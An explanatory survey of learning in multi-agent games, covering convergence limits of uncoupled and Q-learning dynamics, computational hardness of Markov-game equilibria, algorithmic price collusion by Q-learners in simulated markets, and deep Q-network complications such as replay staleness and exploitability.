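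Fictitious play also fails to reach equilibrium in Jordan's game. It approaches a six-sided cycle instead, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026). The idealised WoLF rule can reach equilibrium in two-player, two-action general-sum games because it is not uncoupled. It uses the player's own equilibrium strategy, which depends on the opponent's payoffs.

Some uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate their actions. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule must involve some coordination.

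### Random search and its cost

The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness and memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell study players who know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions. If players remember only the last round and follow a fixed rule, no uncoupled rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in every game that has one. Remembering two rounds is enough if each player repeats its action when no player changed action between the two rounds and its action was a best reply, and otherwise picks an action at random. Play can stop only at an equilibrium, because anywhere else at least one player keeps randomising.

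This search is slow with many players. If ten players have two actions each and the game has one deterministic equilibrium, they must play that equilibrium twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds on average.

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, give a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. It has four steps:

1. The player keeps the same mixed strategy for a long batch of rounds, called a day.
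2. In a small random fraction of rounds, it experiments by choosing an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day, it compares each action's average payoff in the experiments with its average payoff in ordinary rounds.
4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random from a fine grid. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Unlike Arslan and Yüksel's batch learners, regret testers can adopt any mixed strategy in the grid, so they can find the equilibrium of matching pennies. Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, with suitable parameters, the players are within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time, though they may still leave equilibrium occasionally. Germano and Lugosi modify the rule so that strategies converge with probability 1. Foster and Young describe this extension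 as covering all but exceptional games with more than two players, and leave those exceptions open.

The proof's conditions are demanding. For two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they require a tolerance of about 0.0002 and a grid of about 54,000 mixed strategies per player. Each player experiments about once every 77,000 rounds, and a day lasts about 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a million rounds per second, one day would take about 21,000 years, during which each player would test only one strategy. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so much shorter days may work in practice.

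With many players, every uncoupled rule is slow to reach a Nash equilibrium in the worst case. Players initially know only their own payoffs and can learn about the others' payoffs only through their actions, each of which carries little information. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) explains that the number of rounds needed therefore matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the amount of information that players must exchange to find an equilibrium. Hart and Mansour, in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, show that this amount grows exponentially with the number of players for Nash equilibrium but only polynomially for correlated equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that the growth is still exponential for approximate Nash equilibrium when each player has two actions. For two players, *Complexity Theory, Game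 Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives a milder bound: the number of rounds grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of actions.

### Games in which Q-values do not determine the equilibrium

Another limit is on what a table of Q-values can represent. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), study a game with two states and a discount factor of 0.75. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep play in the current state or send it to the other.

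| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Player 1's Q-value at equilibrium | Player 2's Q-value at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

No deterministic stationary policies form an equilibrium. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send, but then player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, but then player 1 prefers to send. The only stationary equilibrium is for player 1 to send with probability 2/3 and player 2 to send with probability 5/12.

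Player 1's payoffs determine the probability that player 2 sends. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 to player 1. Player 1 mixes only if sending is also worth 4, so state 2 must be worth 4/0.75 = 16/3. In state 2, player 1 expects 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability q, player 1 expects 7 − 4q on average, which equals 16/3 when q = 5/12.

Now suppose player 1's reward is 1/4 instead of 0 when it sends, and 13/4 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. If state 2 is worth 5 to player 1, sending is still worth 1/4 + 0.75 × 5 = 4 to player 1, and player 2's keeping is still worth 13/4 + 0.75 × 5 = 7. All eight Q-values are the same as before, but player 2 must now send with probability q = 1/2, because state 2's value to player 1, 7 − 4q, has to equal 5.

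Any method that derives strategies from Q-values alone therefore fails in at least one of the two games. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that such a twin exists for every two-player game that has two states, deterministic transitions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and in which each state has one player choosing between at most two actions.

This limit is stronger than the one in matching pennies, because even both players' complete joint tables are not enough. They omit the value of state 2 to player 1, which is 16/3 in one game and 5 in the other. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing state values as well might solve the problem, but player 2 would need player 1's state values, which an independent learner cannot see.

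### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues also examined value iteration, which applies the updates behind Nash-Q and correlated-Q exactly, with known rewards and transitions. When players take turns, both updates simply choose the acting player's highest-valued action. Starting from zero in the original game, the values never converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. Instead, the chosen actions eventually repeat every five updates. Reversing their order gives a schedule that the players can follow:

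| Step | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

If both players repeat this schedule, neither can gain by deviating at any step. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium and prove that value iteration with a suitable selection rule always finds one in this class of games.

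They also tested randomly generated games with simultaneous moves. In 26 per cent of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the methods reached a stationary equilibrium. One method found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent of games that size, but the players need a shared clock to know which step of the cycle they are on. Friend-or-foe Q does converge in the two-state games, but to policies that are not equilibria. The limit does not apply to actor-critic methods, which store strategies separately from Q-values.

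### Coarse correlated equilibrium and hard problems

Since Nash equilibrium is so difficult to reach, one might aim for a weaker goal, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action while the others follow the distribution. The coin toss in the film game, worth 1.5 to each friend, is an example. A friend who always went to their favourite film would earn 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. In a correlated equilibrium, players must also have no reason to deviate after learning their assigned action, so every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

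Independent learners can reach coarse correlated equilibria in repeated matrix games. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of these equilibria. Several efficient algorithms make a player's average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, whatever the opponents do. The negative results on extending this approach to Markov games rely on PPAD-hardness.

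Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a simple rule gives the points before and after any point in a huge network of paths. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give polynomial-time methods for the whole class. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time method exists for PPAD-hard problems. Many individual games may still be easy, because PPAD-hardness concerns the hardest cases.

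### Why Markov games are harder

The simplest equilibria in a Markov game are stationary, meaning the distribution over joint actions depends only on the current state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute. The problem is hard even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and an error that stays constant as the game grows. This result applies to equilibria in which players can gain almost nothing by deviating, whatever the starting state. If that condition has to hold only for one distribution of starting states, hardness at a constant error depends on a further conjecture.

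The proof turns a circuit into a game. Each state has two actions, and the probability of choosing one of them represents a number in the circuit. Small groups of states act as gates, with rewards that make a player deviate unless the numbers approximately satisfy the gate. An equilibrium therefore gives a solution to the circuit, and finding such a solution is PPAD-hard. Allowing correlated strategies does not make the problem easier, because only one player acts at a time. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the result beyond turn-based games to games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions.

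Equilibria that also depend on the number of steps played are easier to find. If the game is known, the players can compute one by working backwards from the last step. Daskalakis and colleagues give a method that learns one in polynomial time, but the players need a shared source of random numbers.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fully independent learners vanishing regret in three-player games of fixed length, even when they all run the same algorithm. The result assumes that even randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems in polynomial time. The paper proves the same for two players if their policies depend only on the current state and step. Regret here includes the gain from switching to a policy that uses the whole history of the episode.

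These results hold even if the algorithm's designer knows the game and one central program controls all the players, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode. The average of their play over T episodes is then a mixture of only T joint policies, in each of which the players randomise independently. Foster and colleagues show how to convert any two-player matrix game into a Markov game where any such mixture that is a coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, provided T is not exponentially large. A fast no-regret algorithm would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

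If the game is unknown, any algorithm that guarantees low regret for every player must observe a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players, no matter how much computation it uses.

D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify a weaker property that ordinary learners can reach. Roughly, the property is that no player gains on average by replacing its current action in a state with one fixed alternative, if everyone then continues with the policies in use at the time. They prove that a policy-gradient method approaches this property in every finite discounted Markov game. Each player sees only the states and its own actions and payoffs. The expected error falls at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes.

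### What independent learners can still do

Yorulmaz and colleagues extend the hardness result to discounted games. They assume that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than more than polynomial time. It implies that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that independent learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error that shrinks as a suitable power of the game's size.

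They also give an algorithm that gets there more slowly. Each player keeps a strategy for every state at every step and updates it by optimistic mirror descent, a form of mirror descent that uses recent losses to predict the next ones. The players share no random numbers and do not communicate. In games with H steps per episode, the error after T episodes is proportional to

T^(−3/(3H + 1))

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) episodes, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.1, this is about 200 episodes for H = 2 but 20 billion for H = 10.

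In a discounted game, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so the players can ignore everything after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps. The exponent then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so as ε shrinks, the number of episodes grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 200,000 episodes at a discount factor of 0.5, where about 5 steps matter, and about 2 × 10²³ episodes at 0.9, where about 23 steps matter.

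In the basic version, each player receives the exact value of each of its actions after every episode. A second version uses only the player's own experience and has a similar guarantee if play reaches the relevant states often enough. In both, the average of the joint policies approaches equilibrium, but the strategies in use may keep changing.

Coordination makes a large difference. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about 1/ε iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The players can look up expected rewards and transitions given the others' policies, and they use shared random numbers to carry out the final policy.

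### Which limits apply to two-player zero-sum games?

The theorem on uncoupled rules does not apply to two-player zero-sum games. Its proof changes one player's payoffs while leaving another's the same, but in these games each player's payoffs determine the other's. This is why uncoupled rules can converge to equilibrium in all such games.

The limit on joint Q-values does not apply either, because those values determine the minimax strategy in each state, although an independent learner's own values still do not determine it.

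The hardness results for computing equilibria and for learning against copies of the same learner also no longer apply. For a fixed discount factor, Shapley's method finds approximate stationary equilibria in polynomial time, and independent learners can approach them at known polynomial rates.

Foster and colleagues note that no computationally efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret in Markov games against an arbitrary opponent, who may keep changing policy. This result doesn't depend on the opponent's payoffs, so it also applies to zero-sum games. The positive results avoid this limit by assuming either that both players follow the algorithm or that the opponent's strategy settles.

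The exemptions also depend on there being only two players. Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player who has no choices and receives the negative of everyone else's total payoff. The extra player changes nothing for the others, so every limit on general-sum games carries over to zero-sum games with one more player.

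## Do independent Q-learners compete or collude when they set prices?

In simulated markets, independent Q-learners usually converge, although no general theorem guarantees it. They often charge well above the one-shot equilibrium price, and a firm that undercuts its rival sets off a temporary price war. This is possible because the learners remember last period's prices and can react to them, which gives the game many equilibria, from competition to near-monopoly. Details of the learning rule affect which one they reach. Critics doubt that such learning is fast enough to matter in real markets, and researchers disagree about which high prices count as collusion.

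### Two learners in a simulated market

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time, which economists call Bertrand competition. In each period firm i sells

q_i = exp((a_i − p_i)/μ) / [ Σ_j exp((a_j − p_j)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

Here p_i is the firm's price, a_i is the quality of its product, and a₀ is the appeal of buying from neither firm. A higher μ makes buyers less sensitive to price differences. In the baseline, both products have quality 2 and cost 1 to make, μ is 0.25 and a₀ is 0. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn about 0.22 each. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, which earns them about 0.34 each.

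Each firm runs ordinary Q-learning with 15 possible prices, spaced evenly from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and each firm's Q-table has 3,375 entries. A firm sees its rival's last price, but it is still an independent learner because it keeps values only for its own prices. The Q-tables start with the correct values against a rival who chooses prices at random.

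The firms use epsilon-greedy exploration, choosing a price at random in period t with probability exp(−βt), which falls over time. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of β and 100 values of the step size α, and ran 1,000 sessions for each pair. They examined one setting in detail, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004. There, a firm still chooses at random half the time after about 173,000 periods, but less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. It tries each entry in its table about 20 times through exploration alone.

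A session counted as converged once neither firm's greedy price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions converged, after about 400,000 periods with little exploration and several million with a lot. The constant step size did not prevent convergence because demand in the baseline is deterministic, so the main source of noise disappears as exploration fades.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. Average gains ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the parameter grid. In the setting they examined in detail, the average was 85 per cent. Both firms ended on the same constant price in 28 per cent of sessions and on different constant prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, the firms kept cycling, usually between two pairs of prices.

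The result survived many changes to the market, although most of them reduced the gain.

| Change to the detailed setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Identical products | Over 77% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

### What happens when a firm undercuts

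Economists usually call high prices collusive only if the firms also follow a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Without such a scheme, prices may be high simply because the firms have failed to learn that a price cut pays. To look for one, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then forced one firm to undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Afterwards both firms followed their learned strategies.

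When one firm undercut the other, the rival cut its own price, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. Many pairs had settled on a price of 1.78, at which each firm earns about 0.32 per period. A firm that undercuts does best by charging about 1.60, which earns it 0.36 for one period. In the next period the rival drops to about 1.54, and the firm that undercut charges slightly more. If both charged 1.54, each would earn only 0.25, so the firm loses more in the first period of punishment than it gained by undercutting. For pairs at 1.78, undercutting reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Across all sessions, undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

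After a small price cut, both firms lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move away from it first. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible pairs of prices.

### Firms that take turns

Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) studies two Q-learners that take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and each firm reacts only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues summarised an early version of this work in a 2018 draft of their paper. With six possible prices, profits ended about midway between the competitive and collusive levels. The learners settled either on a constant price or on a pattern resembling an Edgeworth cycle, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. With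 12 or 100 possible prices, profits were higher and cycles were much more common.

Calvano and colleagues objected that a two-period commitment is unrealistic because pricing software can change prices very quickly. The commitment also makes high profits less surprising, because in theory no equilibrium of the alternating game is as competitive as the one-shot game. They added that the early version did not analyse the strategies behind the high prices. The published version appears to include this analysis, since Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, cites it as evidence that algorithms can learn "carrot-and-stick" strategies, which combine punishment with a return to cooperation.

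### Why memory creates more than one equilibrium

With only two prices, the pricing game becomes a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where a high price means cooperating and a low price means defecting. In Wunder and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If the players have no memory of past rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although epsilon-greedy learners can drift away from it.

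Now suppose each player can see whether both cooperated in the last round. "Always defect" is still an equilibrium, since cooperating against it only loses money. A second candidate is grim trigger, which cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. Against grim trigger, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if γ is 1/3 or more, so both strategies are equilibria when players are sufficiently patient.

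*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* gives the exact conditions for players who keep exploring. An exploration rate of 0.1 raises the threshold in this game from 0.33 to 0.38, because accidental defections make cooperation less valuable. Some other payoffs also produce an upper threshold. Above it, a very patient player facing grim trigger would rather keep cooperating after a defection, in case the other player cooperates by accident. Grim trigger is then no longer a best reply to itself, and "always defect" is the only equilibrium.

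Grim trigger sustains cooperation poorly among players who explore. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each player departs from its strategy 5 per cent of the time. When both players are cooperating, there is therefore about a 10 per cent chance each round that cooperation breaks down. It then resumes only when both cooperate by accident, which has a 1 in 400 chance of happening each round. In the long run, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5 per cent of rounds. This fits the pricing experiment, in which Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger.

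Players who remember both actions from the last round can also play win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating if both players took the same action and defecting otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again, much like the short price wars in the experiment. This strategy can also be an equilibrium.

### Does learning preserve a collusive equilibrium?

Theory lags behind experiments on this question, as Oberlechner (2025) notes in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study repeated games in which players remember a limited number of past rounds. They prove that Q-learners who start near a strict equilibrium stay there with high probability. In a strict equilibrium, a player who departs from the strategy is strictly worse off, whatever happened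 in recent rounds.

The proof relies on the gap in value between the best and second-best action. Suppose the smallest such gap in any state is 1. If every Q-value starts within 0.25 of its correct value, the highest-valued action can change only after some error reaches 0.5. While nobody explores, new samples keep the errors small. A rival's exploratory action produces one misleading sample, but after many visits to a state, a single sample has little weight. If exploratory actions rarely occur close together, the errors never reach 0.5 and the players' greedy strategies never change.

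This requires extremely little exploration. In the proof, a player explores in round t with probability c/t, where c is a small constant. Even with c = 0.01, a player would explore only about 0.14 times on average in the first million rounds. The firms in the pricing experiment started by choosing prices entirely at random.

The theorem covers a wide range of outcomes because, if players are patient and remember enough rounds, strict equilibria can approximate almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to using fixed actions, including near-monopoly profits. The theorem also shows that competition can persist, since "always defect" is a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", but their theorem supports the weaker claim that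 learning need not undo collusion once it exists. They leave open the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it.

### How slower updates change the odds

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* estimates these basins for a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only whether both cooperated in the previous round. After each batch, the agents move the values that guide their actions a fraction of the way towards the newly learned values. This fraction, the policy learning rate, affects which equilibrium the agents reach but not which equilibria exist.

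This game has four deterministic strategies. When both equilibria exist, grim trigger is the best reply to itself, and "always defect" is the best reply to the other three. If agents start with random strategies and adopt the new values in full after each batch, they reach grim trigger a quarter of the time.

Smaller updates turn some cases into a race. Suppose player 1 always defects and player 2 uses grim trigger. Each one's best reply is the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. Player 1's Q-values are moving towards a table in which cooperation, after a round of mutual cooperation, is better by some amount g₁. Player 2's are moving towards one in which defection is better by g₂. The player with the larger target gap tends to switch first. If their initial gaps are equally likely to take any size up to the same maximum, and updates are very small, the probability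 of ending at grim trigger is

g₁/(2g₂) if g₁ ≤ g₂, and 1 − g₂/(2g₁) otherwise

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with an exploration rate of 0.1, g₂ is always 1. At a discount factor of 0.5, g₁ is about 0.55, and the players reach grim trigger 28 per cent of the time. At 0.9, g₁ is about 7.1, and they reach it 93 per cent of the time. With full updates, they would reach it 50 per cent of the time in both cases. Slower updating therefore makes whichever equilibrium the value gaps favour more likely, and does not inherently favour cooperation.

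Across all starting strategies, the probability of reaching grim trigger lies between 1/16 and 3/4 for any policy learning rate below 1. In one simulated setting, slow updates raised it by nearly 150 per cent from the baseline of one quarter. These simulations gave the agents exact Q-values, so they leave out the effect of sampling errors. The calculation also covers only two players, two actions and two states. Still, it shows that the policy learning rate, which engineers usually choose for stability, can make collusion more or less likely.

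### What the learners can observe

Whether firms learn to collude can also depend on what they observe. Possnig (2024) studies firms that choose quantities rather than prices, using an actor-critic form of Q-learning, and finds a differential equation whose stable resting points are the policies that the algorithms can learn in the long run. If the firms observe only last period's price, they can learn the one-shot equilibrium, provided the one-shot payoffs meet a certain condition. With certain richer information, they never learn that equilibrium but may learn to collude. When they collude, they produce little in one state and punish each other with high output in another.

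Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the analysis to repeated price competition and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning Nash equilibria. Whether the algorithms compete or collude depends on market conditions and on what they observe. The paper uses this result to evaluate policies that restrict the data pricing algorithms may use and policies that encourage competition among the companies supplying the algorithms.

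Learners that cannot see past prices can behave very differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) studies algorithms that observe only the profit from the price they have just charged. It proves that mean-based algorithms, an important class of these, reliably converge to Nash equilibrium in Bertrand competition. Independent algorithms that learn from their own profits therefore do not always arrive at high prices.

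### Are the high prices just a failure to learn?

Algorithms that explore too little, or have not finished learning, may overlook profitable price cuts. Calvano and colleagues suspected that a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak had this kind of problem. Its Q-learners chose quantities and produced less than in the one-shot equilibrium. Output was even lower when the learners had no memory and cared only about immediate profit, although such learners cannot sustain punishments in equilibrium. Cooperation between memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma is a similar case.

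In the pricing experiment, high prices generally did not persist without memory or patience, and a firm generally could not gain by switching strategy, so the same explanation does not seem to hold. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the 12 per cent or so that the price grid alone could produce if both firms chose the nearest price above the competitive one. At a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16 per cent.

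Calvano and colleagues also calculated each firm's exact best reply to its rival's final strategy. In the detailed setting, both firms were playing best replies along the path of play in about half the sessions. On average, a firm gave up only 0.2 per cent of its potential payoff. The average loss did not exceed 1.2 per cent anywhere in the parameter grid. This is a stronger test than the one in Littman's soccer experiment, because it uses the best possible opponent instead of another learner.

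More exploration did not generally restore competition either. Profit gains tended to be highest with extensive exploration and a small step size, though they fell when exploration was too extensive or the step size too small. Across the grid, settings with harsher punishments also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation would be hard to explain if the punishments played no part in keeping profits high.

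Some evidence points to imperfect learning. As the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, although less patient firms should find collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues suggested that a lower discount factor in effect speeds up the updates, which can disrupt learning. Starting values also mattered. When all Q-values started high and random exploration was switched off, the firms colluded almost perfectly. High starting values make a firm try each price in turn, because a price's Q-value falls at first when the firm tries it, but they also prolong cooperation in the memoryless prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the best-reply and undercutting tests with these starting values would help to show which effect explains the near-perfect collusion.

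### What should count as collusion?

Den Boer and Meylahn argued in 2024 that algorithmic collusion needs a proper definition, according to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, which Meylahn co-wrote. In the pricing experiment, the rate of collusion depends heavily on the definition used. If collusion means that undercutting is unprofitable, the firms colluded in more than 95 per cent of cases. If both firms must also be playing best replies along the path of play, about half the sessions qualify. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires best replies after every possible pair of prices, so that carrying out a punishment is in the punisher's interest. The firms very rarely met this standard, although they gave up less than 2 per cent of their potential payoff on average.

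Imperfect monitoring between firms complicates the definition further. In a follow-up study of this case, Denicolò and co-authors found that the learners also punished each other after unfavourable demand shocks, so a price war in such a market does not show that any firm cheated.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2026 that collusion in the pricing experiment takes implausibly long to emerge. In the middle of the parameter grid, convergence took 850,000 periods on average. If firms set prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, during which costs, demand and competitors would probably change.

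Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that convergence was slow and offered several replies. Long before convergence, profits began to rise above the level that random exploration alone would produce, though only modestly at first. Millions of periods could pass within hours or days in financial markets, where trading is much faster, but the researchers had not modelled such a market. Algorithms that update many similar entries at once might also learn faster than one that updates a table one entry at a time. The experiment's design also partly explains the slow convergence, since the strategies could not settle until exploration had almost stopped.

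Firms could also train their algorithms in simulation before using them. To test this, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals and switched off exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of what an algorithm had learned worked only with its original partner. Profits then recovered, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though their profit gain was somewhat lower. Training in advance could therefore shorten learning, but the algorithms would still have to learn to coordinate in the real market.

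## Do the results hold when neural networks replace the value tables?

No general theorem guarantees that competing learners reach equilibrium when deep neural networks store their values, but these learners often behave as the tabular theory predicts. Greedy Q-networks remain easy to exploit in games where players need to randomise. Average strategies are often closer to equilibrium than current ones, and learners with a fixed temperature stop at a smoothed equilibrium. In the largest comparison so far, methods that reward randomness usually came closer to equilibrium than methods built on Q-learning.

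### What deep Q-learning changes

A Q-table for a video game or full-sized poker would be far too large to fill. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, a form of function approximation. The network has adjustable weights θ and turns a description of the state into a Q-value for each action. Similar states tend to get similar values, so the agent can estimate values in states it has never visited.

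The agent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, called the target network. The agent holds it fixed for many updates so that the target does not change with each one. The agent also stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. These samples are more varied than consecutive steps of a game, which are very similar, and storing each experience lets the agent use it many times.

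A tabular update changes one entry, but a network update can change the values of many states at once. This can make learning diverge even for a single agent. Suppose a network with one weight w estimates the value of state A as w and the value of state B as 2w. A always leads to B, B ends the game, and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so each update of A increases a positive w. Each update of B moves w towards 0 and is five times as strong. An agent that visits B after every visit to A therefore converges, but one that samples A more than five times as often as B diverges, even with a target network.

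This failure comes from combining function approximation, off-policy data and targets built from the agent's own estimates. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*).

### Stale memories of a changing opponent

A replay memory causes further trouble when the opponent learns, because old experience reflects strategies the opponent no longer uses. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies remembers the last 1,000 rounds and tried both sides equally often. The opponent showed Heads in the first 900 rounds and has shown Tails ever since. Random samples from this memory give Heads an average payoff of 0.8, although showing Heads now loses every time. Player 1 will keep preferring Heads for another 400 rounds, until half the remembered rounds are ones in which the opponent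 showed Tails.

Early researchers kept the memory short or did without it. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed two alternatives. The first, importance sampling, weights each stored experience by the probability that the other agents would act the same way now, divided by the probability when it happened. If the opponent used to show Heads 90 per cent of the time and now does so 10 per cent of the time, each stored Heads gets a weight of 1/9 and each stored Tails a weight of 9. The weighted payoff for showing Heads is then 0.9 × 1/9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.8, which is correct for the opponent's current play. But a few heavily weighted samples dominate the estimate and make it noisy. The agent must also know the others' action probabilities, which a competitor would rarely reveal.

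The second method adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate to each observation as a "fingerprint". The network can then learn different values for different stages of the other agents' training.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in StarCraft battles, with three or five learning agents fighting an equal number of units controlled by the game. Agents without a replay memory did worst, so replaying even stale experience helped. Fingerprints greatly improved networks that received only the current observation, while importance sampling improved them slightly. Networks that kept information from earlier in the episode gained less, because they could partly infer the stage of training from how randomly their teammates moved. The learners all shared a reward and the enemy did not learn, so the experiment did not test these methods against an adapting opponent.

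### Two Q-networks playing Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two independent deep Q-networks against each other in Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Each network received only the screen as input. In the competitive version, the player who scored received a reward of 1 and the other received −1. Training lasted 12.5 million steps, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first million.

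By the end of training, the ball bounced off the paddles about seven times per point, whereas agents playing at random almost never hit it. The trained agents had also learned to serve sooner, after about 114 frames rather than the roughly 400 it takes when only random actions restart play. The researchers stopped training because the predicted Q-values had stabilised.

However, those values were too high. Two equally skilled players should each expect a future reward of about 0, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues attributed this to a known bias in Q-learning. The algorithm updates each value using the highest estimate among the next possible actions, which tends to be an overestimate.

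Stable values and long rallies do not show that the players were near equilibrium. Tampuu and colleagues did not train a challenger against each player, which was the revealing test in Littman's soccer experiment.

### How far from equilibrium?

Exploitability measures what the best possible challenger would earn. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the average payoff of an opponent who plays a best response and takes each side half the time:

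exploitability = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

J is player 1's expected payoff. The maximum is over player 1's strategies π₁′, and the minimum is over player 2's strategies π₂′. Exploitability is half the Nash gap, so it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, it is 1 if both players always show Heads, 0.2 if both show Heads 60 per cent of the time, and 0 if both show each side half the time. Some papers do not divide by two, and payoffs differ between games, so figures can be compared only within the same study and game.

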